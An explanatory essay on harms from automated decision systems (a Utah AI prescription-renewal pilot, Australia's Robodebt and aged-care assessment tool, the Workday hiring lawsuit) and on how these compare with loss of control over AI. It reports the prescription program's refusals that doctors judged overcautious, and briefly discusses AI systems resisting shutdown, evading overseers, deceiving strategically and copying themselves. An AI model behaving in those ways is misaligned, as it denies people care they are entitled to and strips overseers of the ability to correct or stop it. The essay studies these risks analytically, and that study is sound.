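# Economic and social harms from autonomous computer systems, and how they rank against loss of control

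## Autonomous decisions, near-term risk and long-term risk

Software now makes, or helps to make, decisions about who gets medical care, which applicants get a job interview, what rent a landlord asks and which shares a fund buys. People can lose money, work or care when that software gets something wrong, and sometimes when it works exactly as its makers intended. A small example comes from Utah, where an AI program built by the company Doctronic handles requests to renew prescriptions. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes what happened when a reporter in Salt Lake City tried it. The program refused to renew a drug that it could normally renew, and sent the reporter to a doctor by video. The refusal did no damage because the reporter had refilled the drug recently, but it could have mattered a good deal to somebody who had run out of blood-pressure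 pills.

An autonomous system is software that makes or carries out decisions without a person approving each one. It need not be AI, since software that follows a page of fixed rules also counts if the result takes effect before anyone looks at it. A consequential decision is one that materially changes someone's income, work, housing, care or legal position. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* uses a similar definition, covering decisions that bear on a person's access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services, or on the price and terms a person gets there. It excludes advertising, content moderation and routine scheduling. The governor signed the bill in May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright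 Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The statute also covers non-autonomous software that only ranks, scores or recommends, if its output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

Software systems vary in how much control they have over a decision. At the lowest level of autonomy, the system advises and a person decides. At a higher level, the system decides but a person can override it. At the highest level, the system decides and nobody can override it. For example, a trading program that completes a purchase in a few milliseconds is too fast for anyone to intervene.

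A program can move from advising to deciding without itself changing. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner must authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, so a program that favours a renewal is only advising. A refusal already has more force, because it stands unless a doctor overrides it. The pilot was still in this phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In later phases, the company will check only a sample of cases. Some of that checking will happen after the fact, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If a doctor first sees a renewal a week later, the patient may already have taken the pills, and the doctor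 can correct only the next decision.

In the first five months, doctors agreed with 91% of the program's recommendations to renew but judged 31% of its refusals too cautious, according to Fierce Healthcare. The sample was small, and the doctors worked with Doctronic. Still, those refusals would have stood if nobody had been able to override the program.

A person may also have this power but rarely use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of research on AI risks, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI system's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. Colorado's lawmakers tried to guard against this by defining "meaningful human review" to require that the reviewer have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, look at the primary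 evidence and not simply default to the system's output. A person harmed by a decision may ask for such a review, but the company has to provide it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

### Three kinds of harm

Economic disruption means losses from rapid change or failure, such as lost jobs, market crashes or interrupted services. For example, writers' monthly earnings on one online freelance platform fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Concentration means that a few people or firms come to hold more of the market share, income or decision-making power, as would happen if AI moved earnings from workers to the shareholders of the firms that build or use it. Distributional harm is a loss to some groups while others gain or avoid it, whatever the total effect. For example, a lender's program might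 approve more loans overall but reject more applicants from one part of town.

Total income can rise while becoming less evenly distributed, as an invented example shows. Suppose a translation agency pays ten translators $50,000 a year each. It buys a program for $50,000 a year, keeps four translators at $60,000 to check the output, and sells the same number of translations at the same prices. The agency's yearly costs fall from $500,000 to $290,000, so its owner gains $210,000 a year. The six translators who lost their jobs find other work at $30,000. The ten translators' new wages, the owner's gain and the price of the program (which is income to its seller) total $680,000, compared with $500,000 before. Total income has risen by more than a third, even though six of the translators each earn $20,000 a year less.

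One program caused all three harms here, yet an economist who looked only at the total would record an improvement. The gains would cover the six translators' losses in full, with money left over, but the arrangement doesn't require anyone to pay them.

Real cases are more complicated, partly because the effect on workers depends on which parts of a job the software takes over. According to research summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automating the expert parts of a job tends to open it to more people and lower its pay, while automating the beginner's parts tends to raise the pay and reduce the number of jobs. In both cases, some workers gain and others lose income.

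### The 2015 letter and its two lists

AI researchers have often called harms like these "near-term" and loss of control of AI "long-term". The contrast predates 2015, since a panel on long-term AI futures met in 2008–09, but it took an influential form in January 2015 in an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. Over 70 researchers had signed by 11 January, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Cambridge research centre CSER, and the count later passed 11,000. The signatories had different concerns. They included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who publicly disputed that argument the following year.

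The letter is only a few paragraphs long. The detail is in the accompanying document, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) reissued a year later. It divides research questions into short-term and long-term lists, and economics comes first on the short-term list. The economic questions are which jobs automation would take and in what order, which markets AI might disrupt (finance and insurance were candidates), what policies might soften the losses, and whether GDP per person would remain a useful measure. The paper also describes the problem that the translation agency illustrates: AI might greatly increase humanity's overall wealth while the resulting disparity fell along lines of race, class and gender.

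The long-term list concerns systems that would outdo people at most cognitive tasks, and its last item is control. A system that picks whichever actions best complete its task has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't complete the task while it is off. It also has a reason to gather resources, which help with almost any task. Russell and colleagues therefore wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist when people tried to shut them down or change their purpose.

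The short-term and long-term lists are less distinct than later debate might suggest. Control appears on both, and on the short-term list it means keeping a person in charge of self-driving vehicles and weapons. Economics appears only on the short-term list, although a shift in who receives a country's income could last for generations.

Loss of control, as the long-term list uses the term, is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop important AI systems. It could happen suddenly, if a capable system hid what it was doing, evaded its overseers and blocked attempts to shut it down. It could also happen gradually, as people handed over one decision after another until nobody had the knowledge or the position to take them back. Some researchers call this gradual disempowerment. Many writers associate the sudden form with active resistance by the AI and the gradual form with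 human passivity. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) treats speed and resistance as separate questions, which seems right, since a system could also undermine its overseers slowly.

### Four dimensions under two labels

By 2020 researchers had split into something like two camps over the two lists. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) described hostility between researchers who thought the long-term worries distracted from real problems and researchers who thought those worries mattered far more than everything else. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a set of ten recommendations for AI research and policy, still refers to a "growing divide" and calls both sides' concerns critical.

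Prunkl and Whittlestone argued that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up several different things. One writer they quote defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Harm from today's software that lasts fifty years has no clear place under these definitions. This confusion also obscured what people disagreed about. When Etzioni attacked Bostrom's case in 2016, he cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Two defenders of Bostrom answered that his argument never depended on superhuman AI coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now.

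In place of the labels, they proposed four dimensions, each a continuous range. Capabilities (how advanced the AI is) and impacts (how far into the future its effects reach) both concern time. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose particular problems, since some prefer issues they can already understand well and others prefer issues where the harm could be greatest. It is useful to compare loss of control with the freelance writers' lost earnings on each dimension.

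The writers' losses required no **capabilities** beyond those of ChatGPT in early 2023. Sudden loss of control would require much more advanced ones. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that current systems fell short of the required level but showed early signs of the relevant abilities, including evading oversight and carrying out long plans. Those abilities have been improving. Gradual loss of control is a nearer prospect, because people can come to depend on software that is not especially capable.

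The old labels mislead most on the **impacts** dimension. The writers' earnings fell within months, which sounds near-term, but a person who leaves a trade early may earn less for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone asked whether injustices from current algorithms could have irreversible effects on inequality, and feared that researchers were neglecting the question because it belonged to neither camp. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, an essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, raises the same worry that biased algorithms, unemployment and concentrated power might together lock in far greater global inequality. Loss of control lies towards the lasting end almost by definition, at least for those who define it as a state with no clear way back, regardless of when it might begin.

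**Certainty** depends on how broad the claim is. The fall in writers' earnings was measured, but on only one platform. A claim about jobs in general would be much less certain, because studies of the whole of Denmark and the United States found no discernible link between AI and overall employment. For loss of control, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, including strategic deception, self-preservation and the ability to copy itself. It judged the evidence to make loss of control "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The main weakness was that the experiments took place in artificial settings, which may not show how a system would behave in real use. The grade is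 also limited in late 2026 because the studies covered systems available up to mid-2025 and dealt only with AI that resists control, leaving out the gradual handover of decisions.

Economic harm and loss of control both vary widely in **extremity**. Losing a twentieth of one's monthly earnings is unpleasant but survivable. Economic harm can be much more severe, and some economists argue that AI able to outdo people at nearly every task would cut wages and employment severely. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorted published loss-of-control scenarios by how much harm they involve and how hard it would be to stop. Their scale runs from events that people could contain fairly easily to human extinction. Experts disagree about whether anything near the top of that scale is plausible.

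The most extreme harms tend to be the least certain. The worst outcomes have not happened, so nobody can measure them, and the harms that researchers can measure are mostly smaller. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought this tension might be a central cause of the divide, and they asked researchers to state which dimension they meant when they called something near-term or long-term. They placed most of their own work among the medium- and long-run effects of AI that already exists or soon will, because so few others were studying those effects.

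## Automated benefit decisions: Robodebt and Australia's aged-care assessment tool

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that demanded money back from people on benefits, often based on one crude calculation. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and involved no AI. The government eventually cancelled the debts, refunded the money it had collected and paid compensation twice. A Royal Commission and an anti-corruption inquiry have examined the scheme in detail, so there is little doubt about how it went wrong. In November 2025, the government began using an algorithm to set how much home care older people receive. It also removed assessors' power to change the result, and nobody yet knows how often the algorithm is wrong.

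### How Robodebt raised a debt

People on Australian income support report their earnings each fortnight, because what they earn in a fortnight affects what they receive for it. The tax office has a different figure, each person's pay for the whole year. The Department of Human Services wanted to use the tax figures to find people who had under-reported, and in late 2014 it began to devise an automatic way of doing so. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, which went roughly as follows:

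1. Take the person's pay for the tax year from the tax office's records.
2. Spread it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year.
3. Compare this average with the earnings that the person reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite the person to show that they did not under-report.
5. If they fail to show it, demand repayment of the benefit that the extra income would have cancelled.

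An invented example shows what this could do to an honest claimant. Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefit for the next 13 fortnights, in which she earns nothing. Each time she correctly reports zero. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those 13. Suppose also that the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight without penalty (the "free area") and then remove 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar (the "taper"). The real free areas and tapers varied, but on these figures the software would conclude that she had received too much by

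(A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight.

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525. She actually owes nothing.

Averaging works for people who earn much the same every fortnight. People on benefits often don't, because they do casual or seasonal work or claimed after losing a job. Nobody can tell from an annual total of A$26,000 whether a person earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it, or earned it all in six months and then stopped. Averaging could also understate a real debt. If a man earned all A$26,000 during his six months on benefits and reported none of it, his debt would be calculated on an income of A$1,000 a fortnight when he had actually earned A$2,000.

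The department left people to find the payslips or bank statements that could have settled the matter. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, some had to account for their income in fortnights more than five years earlier. Everybody formally had a chance to contest the result before the department demanded money, but an honest person who had lost the paperwork could receive the same demand as somebody who had cheated.

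### What officials knew

In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had advice that using averages to calculate people's entitlements might not be consistent with the law. In March 2015 a cabinet committee approved Robodebt as one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. According to the Royal Commission, the document the ministers considered mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

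By the end of 2016 people were complaining publicly that the debts were wrong and perhaps unlawful. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 to make improvements. That April the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates federal agencies, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully, and it restarted. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that parts of the averaging process did not comply with social security legislation, and the scheme ended shortly afterwards.

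In July 2023, the Royal Commission found that the scheme had been flawed from the start, often produced inaccurate results and did not calculate income as the law required. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had killed themselves while facing debts under the scheme.

In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they prepared the cabinet submission, and Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison,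 the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. The National Anti-Corruption Commission made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer either official to prosecutors because key statements from its investigation were inadmissible in a criminal court, and the remaining evidence would not have proved an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

Both deceptions weakened a check outside the software. Ministers might have refused the scheme in 2015 if they had known about the legal advice, and the Ombudsman might have stopped it in 2017 if properly informed. The averaging formula explains why so many debts were wrong, but not why the government kept raising them for four years.

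### How much money, and how the totals fit together

Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a first class-action settlement in June 2021. He found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. Lawyers for the group appealed against that settlement in 2024, and the two sides then agreed on a larger one. The Federal Court approved it on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

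Press reports give very different totals for Robodebt because they add up different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| A$1.76 billion | Debts that the government unlawfully claimed |
| A$751 million | The part of those debts that it actually collected |
| A$112 million | Compensation that it paid in 2022 under the first settlement |
| A$475 million | Further compensation under the 2026 settlement |
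| A$548.5 million | The A$475 million, plus A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration |
| About A$2.4 billion | All the debts claimed, plus both settlements and the costs of the second |

The last figure includes about A$1 billion in debts that the government cancelled before collecting anything, so not all of it is money paid to victims. Refunds and compensation together come to about A$1.34 billion. Another common figure, A$1.2 billion, dates from the first settlement in November 2020. It combined about A$720 million in refunds, A$398 million in cancelled debts and the A$112 million in compensation, but the judge later estimated the debts to be much higher. Counts of the people affected also differ because some articles count debts, and one person could have several.

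The timing of the payments may matter to recipients as much as the total. The law firm running the 2026 settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. Anyone who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, about thirteen years after Robodebt began.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool works

Older Australians can get publicly funded help at home, such as nursing, cleaning or meals, through a programme called Support at Home. An assessor first questions them, for up to three hours if their needs are complex, and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. According to an analysis in Aged Care Insite, a trade publication, the questionnaire combines 11 tests, each of which researchers had already validated.

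One algorithm turns the answers into a funding classification, and another turns them into a priority category, which affects how long the person waits. The ongoing classifications run from level 1 to 8 and were worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year when the programme began, so a difference of a few levels can determine whether someone manages at home.

Assessors can also type notes in their own words, but the algorithm doesn't use them. Officials from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing confirmed this at a Senate hearing, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. They said the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. They also said assessors did about 24% of assessments by phone, which presumably makes it harder to notice when someone who claims to be coping isn't.

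An official called an assessment delegate signs off the result but may not change it. When the independent senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for, Julia Atkinson, an assistant secretary at the department, replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said, and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Humans therefore oversee only the inputs, which would not meet Colorado's definition of meaningful human review because the reviewer must be able to change the decision. The tool operates at the highest level of autonomy, even though a trained person spends hours on each case.

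The department told senators that the ban on overrides comes from legislation. Senator Paul Scarr questioned that legal basis in *Senate Speech*. The tool's user guide prohibits overrides, but he said the rule the guide cites does not mention them.

The analysis in Aged Care Insite also warns that each of the 11 tests has its own error rate, and that these errors compound. If, for illustration, each test were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only about 57% of people (0.95^11 ≈ 0.57). The other 43% would not necessarily get the wrong funding, because a single wrong score may not change someone's funding level, and an error upwards can offset one downwards. The effect on funding depends on how the algorithm weighs the scores and where it sets the cutoffs between levels.

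### The government's case for consistency

The department's main defence is that human judgement also produced unfair results. Greg Pugh, another senior official, told the Senate hearing that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often got very different outcomes depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, 20–25% of approvals for the old Home Care packages were at the top level, but the share was as high as 60% in some jurisdictions. Pugh also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent package funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed.

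The gap between 25% and 60% is stronger evidence than the unspent money. Some places have older or sicker populations, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The unspent money is harder to interpret because people may also leave funds unspent when they can't find a care worker or are saving for a bad year.

Even so, a consistent system can make the same error for everyone. Suppose that everyone in a group needs A$30,000 of care a year. Under the old arrangement, strict assessors give half of them A$20,000 and generous assessors give the other half A$40,000. An algorithm then gives everyone A$25,000. Each person's error falls from A$10,000 to A$5,000, and funding no longer depends on which assessor a person gets. But the average award used to be correct, and now everyone gets A$5,000 too little. Critics suspect that something like this has happened. The Aged Care Insite analysis argues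 that the algorithm may set funding systematically lower than experts would, and notes that no studies have examined how well the tool's assessments predict people's service use or outcomes.

The department's testing doesn't settle the question either. It began building prototypes in 2020 and ran a small trial in 2022, in which assessors practised on actors playing older people and could override the result. The government removed this power in the run-up to the 2024–25 budget, against expert advice according to the same analysis, and the change took effect on 1 November 2025. The department also cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023, and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that it used to adjust the classification algorithm. These trials and assessments may well have improved the questions, but they can't show what happens when an assessor disagrees with the algorithm and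 has to accept its result.

At the hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged an outcome. The department could collect useful evidence without much difficulty. It could ask each assessor to record the level they would have chosen, leave the tool's result in force, and send a random sample of disagreements to an expert panel that doesn't know which level the tool chose. That would show how often assessors disagree with the tool and how often they are right when they do.

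### Complaints, reviews and appeals

Most of the available evidence comes from people who complained. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers chose these examples and receive the funding the tool allocates, so the examples are better evidence of which kinds of case the tool gets wrong than of how often it makes mistakes. One of these kinds is probably motor neurone disease, which can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow so quickly that a score based on what they can do today may be out of date within months. Scarr raised the case of someone with the disease who had sought additional support, and the government later made a special exception for such patients.

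Requests for internal review have also increased. The department registered about 800 between 1 November 2025 and the Senate hearing. The opposition Nationals' press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* gives the rise as nearly six-fold in a year. More errors could explain the increase, but so could publicity, or assessors no longer being able to fix a disputed result on the spot.

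The department had finished 181 of those 800 requests and reached a different decision in 24, or about 13%. This figure doesn't show how often the tool is wrong overall. The government expected about half a million assessments in the year, so very few people can have asked for a review, and they are unlikely to be typical. Some of the 24 changes may also have corrected an assessor's data entry rather than a fault in the algorithm.

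A US lawsuit relies on a similar figure. In November 2023 the estates of two dead patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company used these estimates to cut off payment for nursing-home care against doctors' advice. They also put the program's error rate at 90%, because the company or a judge reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and bad faith to proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations are true. Even if the 90% figure is correct for appealed denials, it is not the error rate for all denials. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of policyholders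 appeal. If patients appealed 20 of 10,000 denials and won 18, nobody would have re-examined the other 9,980. The true error rate could then be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were correct, to 99.98%, if none were. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials in general, but some of the patients with the strongest cases may be too ill to appeal.

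### Override or escalation

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, according to *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026), a release from the Greens, who sponsored the bill with the conservative Coalition and Pocock. Only the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let a qualified assessor overturn the tool's result if they judged that it understated a person's needs or priority. It would also require more transparent decision notices and allow a backdated reassessment for anyone assessed after 1 November 2025. To become law, it still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

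The bill deliberately let assessors raise a result but not lower it. That would help people whom the tool had underrated, but it would also bring back some of the old differences between generous and strict assessors. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, said the bill would cost "$6 to $11 billion" and lengthen waits by around five months. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, called these claims unsubstantiated. Spread over half a million assessments, the lower figure comes to A$12,000 each, which is more than the yearly budget at level 1. Overrides would have to be both very common and very large to cost that much annually, so the figure is more plausible as a total for several years.

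On the morning of the vote, Rae promised a narrower change that would let assessment delegates escalate unusual cases to the head of the department, who could then use discretion. Rae expected few people to need this route, because it was meant only for those whose needs the tool "doesn't neatly capture". The government had already begun to let delegates send a completed assessment back to the assessor if they spotted an error. Opposition senators argued that the government could not keep adding exceptions and still claim that the tool worked.

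The Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office had cleared Robodebt in 2017, announced an investigation of the tool in April 2026. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called human oversight essential. In July the Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among several features of the programme that were "all too often accelerating decline" in older people. The others included long waits, higher prices and the way clients share the cost, so it is impossible to say how much of that decline the tool caused.

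The Ombudsman's report, released on 26 October 2026, found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The report's central recommendation was a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. It also found that the department had launched the tool without a meaningful risk assessment, according to The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026). The investigators did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. They noted that the department's trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

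The government accepted six of the ten recommendations. Rae said that the department had accepted the others "at least in principle", but its formal response only noted the override recommendation. Rae conceded that the system "is not always getting it right" but argued that it was still fairer, faster and more accurate than the old one. Rae said that half of applicants now got their assessment within a month, whereas the wait under the old system could reach ten months. This compares a typical wait now with what sounds like one of the longest waits then, so the real improvement is probably smaller than it appears. Even if assessments are faster, that does not show that their results are accurate.

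Parliament passed the escalation route in October, and it is due to start on 11 January 2027. Rae called escalation and override "importantly different". Suppose a widow has arthritis, poor sight and early dementia, all common conditions that the tool's questions cover, but the assessor thinks the resulting level is too low. A delegate with an override could raise it. Under escalation, the assessor would first have to advise that the tool is unsuitable for her, and a departmental delegate would have to agree before anyone tried what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach". That would be hard to argue when the questions cover all her conditions. The route seems better suited to rare diseases than to ordinary cases in which the tool has given a poor answer, though much will depend on how readily the department agrees.

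### Rules for automated decisions across government

A legal power to override automated decisions is of little use if the software doesn't allow it. In 2022 a change in the law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off payments to job seekers who had missed compulsory activities, but nobody updated the largely automated system that handled these cases. It went on stopping payments wrongly for more than two years, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments* reports that the Ombudsman concluded the agencies had acted unlawfully. With the home-care tool, by contrast, the department says the law itself gives officials no discretion.

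The Robodebt Royal Commission had made two recommendations about automated decisions in general. The first was that people affected should have a way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and that the government should publish its business rules and algorithms. The second was that a separate body should monitor and audit automated decisions. The Ombudsman found in October 2026 that the department had complied with neither recommendation in running the home-care tool, and said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The Australian Information Commissioner also reviewed how 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions described the practice on their websites, and recommended steps to help them publish their policies and procedures (OAIC, *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*).

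The government has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due to report to Parliament in the first half of 2027. Outsiders may be able to do some checking before then. With Robodebt, anyone who knew the rule could check a debt using a calculator and a year's payslips. For the home-care tool, the department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but according to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

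## One screening system for many employers: the Workday case

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software. He says they all rejected him, according to Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday’s AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the companies, and more than 15,000 people have since joined the age discrimination claim. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

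### How the software rates applicants

The case centres on a tool called Candidate Skills Match. It extracts the skills named in a job posting, compares them with those in the application, and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The plaintiffs also challenge two features from a company Workday bought in 2024: Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits the job, and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Each employer decides whether to switch these features on.

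A recruiter with 2,000 applications may never open the ones marked low, so a rating meant as advice can work as a rejection. The complaint also alleges that some of the software learns which applicants an employer dislikes and recommends fewer people like them. Workday told the court that this component only connects employers to other companies' tools.

Mobley says one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, points out that nobody has tested what this shows. The timing suggests automation, but an employer's own fixed rule, such as refusing anyone without a required licence, would work just as fast at night. The difference matters legally because the judge, Rita Lin, has said that if Workday's software only applied criteria the employer chose, Workday would be no more liable than the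 maker of a spreadsheet.

A hundred rejections are also weaker evidence than they seem. An applicant with an independent 5% chance of an interview at each company would get none in 100 applications about 0.6% of the time (0.95^100). With a 1% chance, this rises to about 37%. People with the longest runs of rejections are also the most likely to sue.

### What the court has allowed

The plaintiffs mostly rely on disparate impact, a legal theory that doesn't require proof of intent to discriminate. They have to identify a practice, show that a protected group fares significantly worse under it, and show that the practice caused the difference.

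In July 2024 Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She reasoned that the employers had allegedly handed over part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let the plaintiffs notify other applicants over 40 and invite them to join the case. At that stage the plaintiffs needed little more than plausible allegations, so her order is almost no evidence of whether the software is biased. In March 2026 she held that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

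Lin's ruling of 22 June 2026 extended the case to California law. Workday had argued that the state's anti-discrimination rules don't protect people who live elsewhere and apply for jobs elsewhere. Lin rejected this because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She also held that Workday is responsible for its own conduct under that law, whether or not its customers are liable, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it without permission.

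The June ruling also allowed a disability claim to proceed. One plaintiff, who has asthma and has survived cancer, alleges that the software can detect signs of illness, such as gaps for medical leave, even without direct information about who is ill. In a July 2026 lawsuit, twenty-six former Meta employees make a similar allegation about firing. They say the company used AI software to choose people for mass layoffs and relied on measures such as productivity and use of AI tools, which disadvantaged people who had been on medical leave. Meta says that people made the decisions and that the claims lack merit, according to Claims Journal's *Lawsuit Accuses Meta of Using AI to Target Workers With Medical Conditions* (2026).

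Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools assess only qualifications, that it tests them for bias, and that they make no hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else". On 10 November 2026 it asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the claims about race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argued that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people who joined. It also said that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, for lack of data, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

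Workday also argued from the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. This counts against the idea that the software explains the plaintiffs' failures, but the comparison is crude. If employers reject nearly everyone anyway, a tool could halve an older applicant's chances and the declarations would look much the same. Detecting that effect would require comparing success rates by age at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

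### How a shared screen concentrates errors

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. Whatever the court decides, that scale raises the question of algorithmic monoculture, in which many employers rely on the same model, or very similar ones, and so share its errors. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop.

Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If they all use one screening system that gives each applicant the same answer every time, the chance is 20%.

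If a million qualified people each apply to all ten employers, they receive two million wrong rejections whether the employers screen separately or share one system. With separate screens, one to three employers wrongly reject most people, whereas with a shared screen, all ten reject the same 200,000 people and none reject the other 800,000. An employer that checked only its own hiring couldn't tell which arrangement was in use, because it would find a 20% error rate under both.

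The position improves quickly if the ten employers divide themselves evenly among several suppliers whose errors are unrelated:

| Independent suppliers | Qualified applicants whom all ten employers reject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.032% |
| 10 | 0.00001% |

Real suppliers may be less independent than this. Two companies can sell different products that make similar mistakes because both companies used the same language model or training data. This is one reason reliance on a few AI suppliers matters.

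A shared screening algorithm can also leave employers with worse hires, even if it is more accurate than either firm's own method, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found using a model with two firms in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*.

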